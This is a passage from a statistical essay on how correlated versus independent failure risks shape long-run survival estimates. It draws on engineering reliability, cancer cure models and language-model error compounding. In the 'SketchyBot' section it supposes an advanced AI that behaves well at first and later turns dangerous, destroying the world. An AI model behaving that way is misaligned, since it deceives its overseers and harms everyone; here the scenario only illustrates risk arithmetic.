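# Independent and Correlated Failure Risk in Long-Run Survival Estimates

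## Survival, hazard and the rule for multiplying risks

Survival analysis is the statistical study of how long something lasts before an event ends it. Doctors apply it to patients and engineers to machines. Researchers on catastrophic risk have borrowed it for humanity, and AI researchers for programs that work through long tasks. In those two newer uses, the record is usually much shorter than the period of interest, so researchers estimate the risk over a few steps and extrapolate to many. Whether failures at different steps are independent or correlated affects the result, and can affect it far more than the exact size of the risk does.

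If a system has a 1% chance of failing on its first job, its chance of surviving 1,000 jobs depends on how the risks of those jobs are related. If every job carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 0.004%. If the 1% is instead the chance of a built-in defect that breaks the system on its first job, and a system without the defect gets through all thousand jobs, the chance is 99%, about 23,000 times as high. The risk on the first job is 1% in both cases, so that figure alone can't show which case applies.

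### Steps, failures and hazard

A step is one unit of exposure to risk: a job, a request, a month, a century. Whoever builds the model chooses its size.

Many failures can be repaired, so the quantity of interest throughout is the time to the first failure that nobody can undo. Computer science has a similar idea. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) describe a "safety property" of a program as a guarantee that some bad thing never happens while it runs. They add that the bad thing must be irremediable and must happen at an identifiable point. Human extinction and the deletion of a database with no backup both qualify, but a wrong digit that a program catches and corrects does not.

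The survival probability, S(n), is the probability that no failure has occurred in the first n steps, or equivalently that T, the step of the first failure, is greater than n. The hazard at a given step is the probability of failing at that step, given no failure so far. *Hazard functions*, a set of University of Iowa lecture slides by Breheny, defines survival this way. *Discrete Time Models*, by Rodríguez, defines survival to a step as reaching it, whether or not the system then gets through it, so its products of per-step survival probabilities stop one term earlier.

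Hazard and survival are two descriptions of the same thing, and a short argument connects them. To survive two steps, a system must survive the first and then, having done so, survive the second. The chance of the first is 1 minus the first hazard. The chance of the second, given the first, is 1 minus the second hazard, because the hazard already has "given no failure so far" in its definition. Multiply the two and the result is S(2). The same move works for a third step and a fourth, which gives the product formula:

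S(n) = (1 - h₁) × (1 - h₂) × ... × (1 - hₙ)

where h₁ is the hazard at step 1 and so on. With hazards of 10%, 5% and 2%, for instance, survival through three steps is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 84%.

The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability alone, so it holds whether or not the risks are independent or equal. It gives both answers to the opening question. A hazard of 1% at each of 1,000 steps gives a survival probability of 0.004%, while a hazard of 1% at the first step and zero at the other 999 gives 99%. The hazards already account for any dependence between steps, so a dispute about long-run survival is a dispute about later hazards, such as the hazard at step 500 for a system that has survived the first 499.

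### Geometric compounding

If the hazard is the same number p at every step, the product collapses to

S(n) = (1 - p)^n

This is geometric compounding. It falls very quickly once n gets much larger than 1/p:

| Hazard per step | S(100) | S(1,000) | S(10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.0043% | about 2 in 10^44 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

For small p, survival depends almost entirely on the product pn, and exp(-pn) is a good approximation. Cutting the risk tenfold therefore allows ten times as many steps for nearly the same chance of survival, which is why nearly the same numbers recur along the diagonals. When pn = 1, survival is about 37%. The approximation is slightly too high, by a factor of roughly exp(p²n/2). At p = 1% and n = 1,000, it gives 0.0045%, while the exact figure is 0.0043%. The approximation becomes exact as the steps shrink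 towards zero length, and Breheny gives the continuous version, exp(-λt) for a constant hazard rate λ.

The rule is often more useful when solved for the number of steps a system can take before its survival drops to some level s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and get ln(s)/ln(1 - p). At a hazard of 1%, survival falls to one half after 69 steps; at 0.1%, after 693. They draw a reasonable, optimistic conclusion: a model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks barely better on a short test but can handle tasks ten times as long. Even so, a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps requires a hazard of about 1 in 100,000.

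A constant hazard also implies that the past is irrelevant. A system with 10,000 clean jobs behind it faces the next one with exactly the risk it had at the start. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, puts the consequence as a rule of thumb: double the length of the task and you square the probability of success. A program with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. (Ord proposed that AI agents really do behave like this, a hypothesis that he now considers probably wrong, as Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports.)

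People often multiply risks this way. Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as saying that a 1% error rate over a plan of 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest", and that by the end the correctness of the answer is random. Under the rule, the chance of 5,000 flawless steps is about 1.5 in 10^22, far lower than the 50% chance of guessing correctly between two options. The same curve appears in work on extinction. The blog post *Survivorship curves and existential risk* supposes that disasters strike at a rate λ and that each has a probability p of killing everyone, so that the probability of survival to time t is exp(-pλt). The post warns that this curve may mislead if the disasters are sufficiently correlated.

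The geometric curve describes some real systems reasonably well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted three shapes (geometric, linear and threshold) to the success rates of language models on tasks of increasing length, using 10,664 recorded runs. The geometric shape fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, accuracy followed a threshold or a cliff, where strong models stayed near perfect up to some critical length. But none of the three shapes falls early and then levels off, so the comparison could not have identified a curve of that kind.

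### Same risk and independent risk

The best-known use of the rule in AI is an argument associated with the researcher Yann LeCun. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is right only 37% of the time, and much longer answers are almost always wrong. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but identifies three assumptions behind it, namely that the error probability is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error is recoverable. The third holds under the definition of failure above, which excludes errors that the system repairs. The first two are separate assumptions, though they are easily confused.

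Steps are independent when learning the outcome of some does not change the probabilities at the others. Abraham de Moivre stated the multiplication rule for independent events in 1718 in *The Doctrine of Chances*. As quoted in a Leiden University chronology, he wrote that the probability of two independent events both happening "will be the Product of those Fractions", meaning their individual probabilities, which need not be equal.

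If independent steps alternate between a 0.5% and a 1.5% risk of failure, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.0043%, the same to two significant figures as with a steady 1% risk. Uneven risk hardly matters when it has no trend. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about models repeating a simple operation many times. If the positions in the output are independent, accuracy decays exponentially even when the risk varies at random from one position to another. The accuracy observed in the study instead dropped sharply, typically between 10 and 300 items, and the study proposes that errors at different positions are coupled. That may be right, but a sharp drop alone does not prove it, because independent risks that rise steadily along the sequence would also produce one.

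A downward trend in risk matters just as much as correlation, because it can keep the chance of survival from falling toward zero even when the steps are independent. If the risk starts at 1% and halves at every step, the chance of survival never falls below 98%. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* concludes that humanity can likewise survive indefinitely if the hazard declines fast enough.

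Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute both the equal risks and the independence assumed in the argument against language models. They say that some tokens matter much more than others and that errors cluster. Their replacement formula splits the text into k "key" tokens with a high error rate and n - k ordinary ones with a very low rate, and multiplies the two survival probabilities. The formula still treats errors as independent, so any improvement in predicted survival comes from unequal risk, above all from the hypothesis that k grows more slowly than the length of the text. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the formula's three quantities jointly on a single benchmark.

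Risks can be equal without being independent. In the case of the built-in defect, every job, including job 700, has a 1% chance of going wrong when assessed before the start. But the hazard is not constant, because a system that has reached job 700 without failing cannot have the defect. Probably the most common mistake in this subject is to establish that each step carries a 1% risk and then put 1% into the product formula, which requires the risk given survival so far.

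Some dependence between failures does not affect S(n). Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running total, one addition per turn, and edited the record of earlier turns that the models could see. Planting errors in the record made later errors more likely, at least for models that answer without first reasoning at length. If the first wrong total counts as the failure, this dependence does not affect survival, because it only acts after that failure. But even when the record contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the hazard was rising for models that had not yet made an error, and this does affect S(n).

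### Correlation between failures

Correlation puts a number on how far two steps depart from independence. Zhao uses it for two runs of the same AI task. Write S for the chance that a single run succeeds; the correlation is then

(P(both succeed) - S²) / (S(1 - S))

The numerator compares the actual chance of a double success with the chance under independence, and the denominator scales the result so that 1 means the two runs always share the same fate. The formula works just as well for two steps with equal risk, and counting failures instead of successes gives the same value. Here are two steps that each fail 1% of the time:

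| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.01% | 0.505% | 1% |
| Only the first fails | 0.99% | 0.495% | 0% |
| Only the second fails | 0.99% | 0.495% | 0% |
| Neither fails, S(2) | 98.01% | 98.505% | 99% |
| Hazard at the second step | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |

When a failure is irreversible, the "both fail" row is hypothetical because the system never reaches the second step after failing the first. One can still estimate it from copies of the system or from tests that allow a restart.

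After two steps, the extremes differ by less than one percentage point, which would take a lot of testing to detect. The hazards in the bottom row lead to larger differences over more steps because they enter the product repeatedly. Negative correlation, where one failure makes another less likely, can have very little effect at this level of risk because the correlation cannot go below about -0.01 and S(2) cannot go below 98%.

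The correlations between pairs of steps are not enough to determine survival over three or more steps. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed. Step 1 fails if the first coin lands heads, step 2 fails if the second does, and step 3 fails if the coins disagree. Each step fails half the time, and any two steps are independent. Multiplying the three survival probabilities gives 12.5%, but the true chance of surviving all three steps is 25%, because surviving the first two requires two tails, which guarantees surviving the third. Geometric compounding requires independence across all the steps together, which is a much stronger condition than independence between each pair.

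Without an assumption such as independence, a 1% risk of failure on each of 1,000 jobs only tells us that the chance of surviving them all is between zero and 99%. It cannot exceed 99% because the system has to survive the first job. It can be zero if, for example, a machine is certain to break exactly once in its first 100 jobs and is equally likely to break on each. The risk on each of those jobs is 1%, but the machine cannot complete all 100 without breaking.

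## A fixed latent flaw and the level at which survival settles

A latent flaw is a defect that a system either has or lacks before its first step, and the observer doesn't know which. Let q be the probability that the flaw is present. A flawed system fails at each step with probability h, independently of the other steps, and a sound one never fails. By geometric compounding, a flawed system survives n steps with probability (1 - h)^n, while a sound one survives with certainty. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

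S(n) = (1 - q) + q(1 - h)^n

As long as h is above zero, the second term shrinks toward zero and S(n) settles at the immune fraction, 1 - q, which is the probability that the flaw is absent. The severity of the flaw affects only how quickly survival approaches that level. With q = 10%, survival comes within one percentage point of 90% after 22 steps if h is 10%, and after 2,302 steps if h is 0.1%.

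The risk at the first step is qh. The steady 1% risk from the opening example has q = 100% and h = 1%, and the built-in defect has q = 1% and h = 100%. Other pairs with the same product give every long-run survival level between 0% and 99%.

The steps in this model are correlated only because they share the flaw, so they are independent once we know whether it is present. The correlation between any two steps is h(1 - q)/(1 - qh), which is about 0.09 when q and h are both 10%. Even with this weak correlation, survival over 1,000 steps is 90%, compared with 0.004% for independent steps with the same failure rate.

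### Any spread of hazards

A real system might have several possible flaws, some much worse than others. The general mixture model covers this by letting the hazard P take a value from some distribution F before the first step and keep it from then on. For a given P, the steps are independent, so survival is the average of the geometric curve over F:

S(n) = E[(1 - P)^n]

The two-case model is the version in which P equals h with probability q and zero otherwise.

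As n grows, S(n) tends to the probability that P is exactly zero. To prove it, pick a small threshold c and sort the possible hazards into three groups. Hazards of exactly zero contribute their full probability to S(n), however large n is. Hazards above zero but no greater than c contribute at most their own probability, and hazards above c contribute at most (1 - c)^n. Therefore

Pr(P = 0) ≤ S(n) ≤ Pr(P = 0) + Pr(0 < P ≤ c) + (1 - c)^n

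We can make the middle term on the right as small as we like by choosing c small enough, because no positive hazard lies below every threshold. With c fixed, a large enough n makes the last term negligible too, leaving only Pr(P = 0).

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use this model for safety-critical software such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant. P is the unknown probability that the software fails when next called upon, and its distribution represents an assessor's beliefs. They allow for assessors who can only assign probabilities to ranges of P, which is probably how most people think about small risks. But ranges don't determine the long-run level of survival. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that P is at most one in a million, but can't be more specific. If the whole 90%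 is assigned to P being exactly zero, the probability of survival never drops below 90%. If it is assigned to P being one in a million, and the other 10% to certain failure, the probability of survival is 33% after a million demands and 0.004% after ten million.

Salako and Muhammad also caution that the successes and failures of real software may depend on one another in ways a fixed P does not capture. They cite earlier work in which small departures from the model had a large effect.

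### What de Finetti's theorem adds

Modeling the hazard as a value fixed once and for all requires only that the sequence of successes and failures be infinite and exchangeable, not that some mechanism inside the machine set the value. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering any finite number of steps leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probability of a particular pattern depends on how many failures it contains and not on where they fall. De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence of successes and failures is a mixture of independent sequences, each with its own constant hazard.

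An observer who sees no reason to treat step 7 differently from step 700, and who can imagine the steps going on forever, already has a mixture model over per-step hazards, even if no real hidden quantity sets the hazard. The long-run survival probability is the weight that mixture puts on a hazard of zero. Geometric compounding is the special case with all the weight on a single hazard. Assuming that no step is special is therefore much weaker than assuming that the steps are independent.

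The theorem applies only to infinite exchangeable sequences. Exchangeability rules out wear, learning and any other trend, and it must hold for the whole sequence of successes and failures, including the hypothetical steps after an irreversible failure. The earlier example of a machine that breaks exactly once in its first 100 jobs shows why the sequence must be infinite. It is exchangeable over those jobs, but no mixture reproduces it, because the first break rules out a second, and in a mixture one failure can never make another less likely.

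### Four models that start at 1%

All four models below have a 1% risk of failure at the first step. The fourth draws its hazard, p, from a Beta distribution, a standard family for an unknown probability. It uses Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1% and a density of 99(1 - p)^98 that is highest at zero and falls steadily from there. Averaging (1 - p)^n over that density gives the probability of surviving n steps, S(n) = 99/(99 + n).

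| Model | S(10) | S(100) | S(1,000) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.0043% | 0 |
| Flaw with q = 1%, h = 100% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99% |
| Flaw with q = 10%, h = 10% | 93.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Hazard from Beta(1, 99) | 90.8% | 49.7% | 9.0% | 0 |

The constant hazard gives the lowest survival in every column. More generally, for the same first-step risk, a spread of possible hazards never gives lower survival than a single known one. The probability of surviving n steps, (1 - p)^n, is a convex function of the hazard p, so its average is at least its value at the average hazard.

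After ten steps, survival under the Beta model is within half a percentage point of survival under the constant hazard, but after 1,000 steps it is about 2,000 times as high. Under the constant hazard, survival falls tenfold every 229 steps, whereas under the Beta model the total number of steps must grow roughly tenfold for survival to fall that much, once that number is large. Failure is still certain eventually under the Beta model, but the average number of steps before it is infinite, because the survival probabilities, 99/(99 + n) after n steps, add up to more than any finite number.

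Under Beta(1, 99), the hazard has a 9.4% chance of being below one in a thousand and about a 0.01% chance of being below one in a million, but no chance of being exactly zero. So every system in the mixture eventually fails, though some take an extremely long time.

Lasting survival is therefore possible only if there is some probability that the failure rate is exactly zero. Someone who has no idea whether the risk per step is 1% or one in a billion, but is sure it isn't zero, must still predict eventual failure with certainty. If we move 5% of the weight in the Beta model to a rate of zero, the probability of survival settles at 5%, and the remaining 95% affects only how it falls to that level.

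In practice, it can be hard to tell whether survival has settled at a level or is still slowly declining. Beta(0.1, 9.9) also has a mean of 1%, but much more of its weight lies close to zero. Survival under it is about 63% after a thousand steps, 31% after a million and 16% after a billion. The curve eventually approaches zero, but someone who saw only a few hundred steps of its tail could easily mistake it for a plateau.

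### Background risk

A hazard of exactly zero is a lot to ask of anything physical. A machine without a design flaw can still burn down with the building. Suppose every system, flawed or sound, also faces a small independent background risk e at each step. To survive, it has to escape both dangers, so the two survival probabilities multiply:

S(n) = (1 - e)^n × [(1 - q) + q(1 - h)^n]

For any background risk e above zero, the first factor goes to zero, and so does survival, but this can take a very long time. With q and h at 10% and e at one in a million, survival drops to about 90% within a few dozen steps and is still 89.1% after 10,000 steps. It falls to 45% after about 693,000 steps and below 1% after 4.5 million.

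The survival curve therefore falls, levels off near 90%, and then falls again toward zero. It levels off only if the background risk is much smaller than h, so that nearly all the flawed systems fail before the background risk causes many failures. If the two are similar in size, the declines merge. The 90% level matters far more than the limit of zero to someone planning for 10,000 steps, but only the limit matters for permanent survival, in which case the size of e affects only when failure occurs.

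### How fast the hazard has to fall

All these limits follow from one test. The average hazard hₙ is the observer's forecast of the risk at step n, given no failure so far. If every hₙ is below 1, the probability of surviving forever is positive exactly when the sum of all the hₙ is finite.

Since 1 - x is never greater than exp(-x), the product formula gives S(n) ≤ exp(-(h₁ + ... + hₙ)), which goes to zero if the sum grows without bound. If the sum is finite instead, the hazards beyond some point total less than one half. The chance of any failure after that point is at most that total, so a system that reaches it survives from then on with a probability of at least one half. The chance of reaching that point is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many nonzero factors.

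In the Beta model, the average hazard at step n is 1/(99 + n). It falls from 1% at the first step to 0.5% at step 101 and about 0.09% at step 1,001, because surviving longer makes the higher hazards less likely. The hazard approaches zero, but so slowly that the sum of the hazards grows like the logarithm of n, without limit, and survival falls to zero. If the hazard at step n is 1/(n + 9)² instead, it also starts at 1%, but the sum is finite and survival settles at exactly 90%. With a background risk of e per step, the hazard never falls below e, so the sum is infinite and survival again falls to zero.

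The blog post *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes a risk that falls as a power of time, but more slowly than 1/n. Survival then follows a Weibull curve, a stretched version of the exponential, and goes to zero. The post also describes a population that grows exponentially and becomes harder to wipe out as it grows. Its risk falls exponentially, and it has some chance of lasting forever.

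### How medicine estimates the plateau

Medical statisticians have worked with the two-case model since 1949, under the name of the mixture cure model. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace it to Boag, who collected the survival times of cancer patients from a number of centres in England. Among those who died, the times followed a lognormal curve quite well. Boag reasoned that a sample of patients treated early enough would also include a large group still alive and free of symptoms ten years later, so he added a permanently cured proportion to the model. Berkson and Gage developed it further in 1952. In the usual notation,

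S(t) = π + (1 - π)S_u(t)

where π is the cured share and S_u(t) is the survival of the uncured. If the uncured have a constant hazard, this is the two-case formula in continuous time, with π in place of 1 - q. Boag found that this version fitted his breast cancer data slightly better than the lognormal one, but he preferred the lognormal because it also described the other cancers he had studied.

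In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) connect the formula with the general mixture. A person's frailty is their own multiplier on the hazard, and a cured group corresponds to a positive probability that frailty is exactly zero. Putter and Andersen add that survival settles at π only if the total hazard of the uncured is infinite, a condition the two-case model meets automatically. Otherwise some of the uncured never have the event either, and the curve levels off above π.

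The rival promotion time model has no immune group. Everyone has a hazard that fades over time and adds up to a finite total θ, so survival levels off at exp(-θ). Either model can produce any survival curve with a plateau, so the curve alone isn't enough to tell whether some patients are immune or everyone's risk is fading.

The simplest estimate of the cured share comes from the Kaplan-Meier curve, which is the product formula with measured hazards. At each time of death, the statistician divides the number of deaths by the number of patients still under observation, subtracts the result from 1, and multiplies the curve's previous value by the difference. A patient who leaves the study alive, called a censored patient, counts as at risk until the last contact and then drops out of the denominator. If the curve is flat at its right-hand end, its height there is the estimated cured share.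 For Boag's 121 breast cancer patients, Maller and colleagues put this share at 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 48%. The curve is level from about 90 months onwards, apart from one death at 120.6 months.

The alternative is to assume a shape for S_u(t) and find the cured share π and the shape parameters that make the data most probable. A death at time t contributes (1 - π) times the uncured group's probability density at t. A patient still alive at time t contributes π + (1 - π)S_u(t), since that patient may be cured, or uncured but not yet dead.

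### Why short follow-up cannot establish a plateau

Researchers can separate those two possibilities only by waiting. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) requires follow-up long enough for the survival of uncured patients to come close to zero. If the study stops earlier, the final height of the Kaplan-Meier curve includes uncured patients who have not yet had the event, so it overestimates the cured share. *Cure rate estimation with insufficient follow-up* likewise treats that height as an unbiased estimate only when follow-up is long enough. Adding more patients doesn't solve the problem. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) distinguishes a formula that splits uniquely into cured and uncured parts from data that allow the split, and without sufficient follow-up, several cured shares can fit the data equally well.

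In *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets*, Green, Kurt and colleagues (2025) took 60 months of follow-up data from CheckMate 067, a melanoma trial of 945 patients on three drug regimens, and cut them off at 12 and 30 months to see what an analyst would have concluded earlier. At 12 months, a model with lognormal survival for the uncured overestimated the cured share for overall survival, relative to the full data, and a model with exponential survival underestimated it. They note that an analyst at that point could not have told which was right, if either was. They got better early estimates from the exponential model by assuming that the cured share for death is similar to the one for disease progression, which shows up sooner. That assumption is reasonable for these drugs, but it relies on outside information, and the lognormal model's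 estimate was still too high with it. Even with the full 60 months, the results depended somewhat on the assumed shape of the survival curve. They report an earlier analysis in which the cured share for one of the drugs, ipilimumab, ranged from 16% to 26% across the shapes tried.

Researchers often judge whether follow-up is long enough by the length of the flat stretch at the end of the survival curve. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, consider this unreliable. They also find it unrealistic to require that no uncured patient could have the event after the study ends, because relapses after 20 years are rare but do happen. They instead test whether fewer than 1% of uncured patients would have the event after that point. By this test, follow-up was sufficient in a group of 286 breast cancer patients, where the last event came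 at 80 months and follow-up ran to 171. In a registry cohort of 1,233 patients diagnosed in 1992, the last death from breast cancer came at 341 months out of 347, and even 29 years of follow-up was too short by the same test. With a looser threshold of 2.5%, the registry follow-up was sufficient if they assumed that deaths from the cancer are negligible after 30 years, but not if they assumed 40.

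Putter and Andersen built a case in which formal tests fail outright. They simulated 5,000 patients whose hazard rises and falls like a wave, dipping close to zero at regular intervals. Nobody is cured, and true survival goes to zero. When they ended follow-up during the first dip, the survival curves for the two halves of the sample levelled off. Standard tests indicated a significant plateau and sufficient follow-up, and a fitted cure model put the cured shares at 56% and 54%. When they extended follow-up to the next dip, the same procedure indicated another plateau, at about 25%. They accept that the wave looks contrived, but a trial that checks for progression only at scheduled visits also produces curves that drop at the visits and stay flat in between, and late in a trial the visits are often far apart. Yuen and Musta's test would not be safe here either, because it assumes that events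 become steadily rarer in the tail.

Background risk complicates the definition of "cure", because no patient is immune to death from all causes. *Modeling of the cure fraction in survival studies* (Lambert, 2007) gives the definition used in population studies of cancer, which is that the death rate among patients has returned to the rate expected in the general population. Green and colleagues therefore multiply the whole cure formula by a background survival curve from World Health Organization life tables, just as the factor (1 - e)^n multiplies the two-case model.

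Ignoring background risk can lead to the wrong explanation for a plateau. Putter and Andersen reanalysed 1,406 leukaemia patients after bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. Patients over 30 died in remission at more than twice the rate of younger patients. If those who died without relapsing are treated as if they had just left the study, the Kaplan-Meier curve for relapse levels off after about 120 months. A cure model then estimates that 87% of the older patients are cured, against 84% of the younger ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but it would suggest that older patients do better. Putter and Andersen conclude instead that older patients tend to die before they can relapse.

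They advise using cure models rarely in medicine and modeling the competing causes of death directly. This is persuasive for cancer recurrence, where often the only evidence of immunity is that the survival curve flattens at the end. It is less persuasive where biology gives a separate reason to expect a hazard of zero. Maller and colleagues give the example of infectious disease, where an immune person never catches the infection however long the follow-up, and cite an analysis of children immune to malaria.

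## Epistemic and aleatory risk, and how often the uncertain thing is redrawn

Engineers often sort uncertainty into two kinds, chance and missing knowledge. These seem to match the two models of survival, with independent accidents as chance and a latent flaw as missing knowledge. Risks from chance often compound over many steps, while risks from missing knowledge often do not, but there are exceptions in both groups.

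Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. The next toss of a fair coin is the usual example of aleatory uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether a coin is fair or lands heads 75% of the time is epistemic, since enough tosses would settle it.

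On this definition, the label for the same uncertainty can change. In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci explain how Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen treat a problem that unfolds over time. Uncertainty is epistemic while someone can still look for more information, becomes aleatory when they stop looking, and becomes epistemic again if they find something new to investigate. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen conclude that the label is a subjective choice, which modellers use to tell other people which uncertainty they intend to reduce.

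The choice of model can also change whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatory. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of a review of methods for estimating earthquake hazard, compares two ways to model a site in the eastern United States. An analyst can treat earthquakes as random events spread evenly over a region, or can model individual faults, each with an uncertain location, extent and state of stress. Geologists know so little about these faults that both models give about the same total uncertainty and average hazard, but the fault model has far more epistemic uncertainty.

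### Why the distinction matters for survival

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still think the labels are useful, mainly because epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another. An analyst who overlooks this may multiply the events' probabilities as if they were independent.

*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple structure to show how large the error can be. The structure's resistance follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load on it has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The structure fails if the load exceeds the resistance, and the probability of this is 0.267%.

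Suppose this is the risk in a single year. Compounding it over a century gives a survival probability of 76.5%, but that calculation assumes a new resistance every year as well as a new load. A real structure mostly keeps the resistance it had when it was built. If only the load changes from year to year, the survival probability is about 97.5%, because most of the risk is confined to the few structures that turned out weak.

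Before construction, an engineer might call the resistance aleatory, since it depends on how the concrete happens to set. After construction, the resistance is a fixed number that someone could measure, so the engineer might call it epistemic. If nobody measures it, the survival probability is 97.5% under either label.

### The SketchyBot argument

The same issue comes up in an argument about a hypothetical AI system called SketchyBot. Running one copy for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, so running it for five years (60 months) has a 1 - 0.95^60 chance, or about 95%. In the argument, the same calculation applies to many copies running side by side.

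The person who made this argument later withdrew it, on the following grounds:

1. The 5% is an average over different pictures of how the world works, weighted by how likely each one seems. It therefore mixes epistemic and aleatory uncertainty.
2. Suppose all of it is epistemic. There is a 95% chance that SketchyBot is completely safe and a 5% chance that running it for even a day destroys the world.
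3. The total risk is then 5%, however long SketchyBot runs. Anyone still alive after the first day can conclude that it is safe.
4. So the compounding to 95% is valid only if the 5% expresses purely aleatory uncertainty.

The third step depends on the flaw acting immediately. The argument's author added that an advanced AI system might behave well for a while and turn dangerous later, so early good behavior is some evidence of safety, but not strong evidence. If the flaw acts slowly, the total risk is still 5%, spread over a longer period.

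The example in the second step is correct and is enough to refute the 95% figure as a general result. But the conclusion goes further, implying that epistemic risk never compounds and suggesting that aleatory risk always does. Two counterexamples from the discussion that followed show that neither is true.

In one of them, chance settles the system's values at the moment someone first switches it on, with a 95% probability that they are good and a 5% probability that they are disastrous. This is aleatory uncertainty, because no amount of study beforehand would reveal the result. Yet the risk is 5% after a month and still 5% after a decade. Running more copies adds nothing if they all inherit the same values. (If each copy drew its own values at switch-on, 60 copies would bring the risk back up to 95%.)

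The other counterexample is a deterministic system with perfect values that is still vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a model to go wrong. Suppose 1% of all possible questions are adversarial, and nobody knows which ones. The system always gives the same response to the same question, so the uncertainty is epistemic. But each new question has a roughly independent 1% chance of being adversarial, so the chance of getting through 100 different questions without a failure is 36.6%. If someone asks the same question 100 times, that chance is 99%.

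The probability does not depend on chance in the user's choice of questions. If the user writes down all 100 questions in advance, the outcome is already determined and only ignorance remains, but the probability is still 36.6% for someone who sees no connection between the list and the bad inputs. Someone who expects bad inputs to cluster around certain topics should not multiply the per-question probabilities if the questions are all on one topic.

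The author of the original argument accepted both counterexamples, and agreed that the property needed for compounding is independence between months. Here are the four combinations:

| | Drawn once and then kept | Drawn afresh at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatory | Chance settles an AI system's values at switch-on. The risk does not compound. | At any moment, a cosmic ray may corrupt a running machine. The risk compounds. |
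| Epistemic | Nobody knows whether a design is safe or fatally flawed. The risk does not compound. | Each new question may be one of the unknown inputs on which a system fails. The risk compounds. |

Whether the risk compounds depends on the column, not the row. In the bottom right cell, the set of bad inputs stays the same, but each new question samples a different part of it.

The National Academies panel uses a coin toss to show that the labels don't matter for a single decision. A rational person should bet the same way before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatory, and after it, when the result is still hidden and the uncertainty is epistemic. The example extends to ten bets on heads. The chance of winning all ten is 50% if they depend on one toss, and about 0.1% if each has its own toss. Both figures are the same before the coins are tossed and after they land, as long as the results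 are hidden.

People probably keep using the mistaken rule because the labels and the columns so often match. Li and colleagues describe hierarchical models with an outer layer for epistemic uncertainty and an inner layer for aleatory uncertainty. In their example of wind on a building, the long-term statistics of the wind are uncertain because the data are limited, while the wind varies at random. The statistics are usually fixed but unknown and the wind is new each time, so an analyst who goes by the labels will often get the right curve.

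### How often the hazard changes

The difference between the columns comes down to where the average goes. Let P be an uncertain hazard. If P takes one value and keeps it, survival is the mixture from the previous section:

S(n) = E[(1 - P)^n]

If P instead takes a new, independent value at every step, the survival probabilities of the steps are independent, and the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Therefore

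S(n) = (1 - E[P])^n

This formula depends on the mean of P but not on its spread. A hazard that jumps at random between 0% and 10%, with equal chances, gives the same survival curve as a steady 5%.

Many real cases lie in between, with a hazard that stays the same for a while and then changes. If it takes a new independent value every k steps, and n is a multiple of k, then

S(n) = (E[(1 - P)^k])^(n/k)

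Setting k = n gives the fixed case, and setting k = 1 gives a fresh draw at every step. Suppose each newly trained version of SketchyBot has an independent 5% chance of destroying the world as soon as it runs, and is otherwise safe. Over five years, the world has a 95% chance of surviving if the developer keeps one version, a 77% chance if the developer trains a new version every year (five draws), and a 4.6% chance if the developer trains a new version every month (60 draws).

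These figures apply if each version's risk is independent of the others. In practice, successive versions often share data and methods, so a safe version is some evidence that the next one will be safe too. With yearly releases, survival would then probably be between 77% and 95%.

Which model is right is also uncertain, but the answer stays fixed over time. Suppose someone is 90% confident that chance settles an AI system's values once, at switch-on, but gives a 10% probability to the system making a fresh decision every month about whether to destroy the world. Under both models, the risk in the first month is 5%. Estimated survival over five years is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 4.6%, or about 86%, so doubt about the model lowers the estimate from 95%. For someone who began with the monthly model, the same doubt would raise it from 4.6%. Admitting more epistemic uncertainty moves the forecast toward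 whichever models the forecaster had left out, which can make the long-run outlook better or worse.

### Risk per second or risk in total

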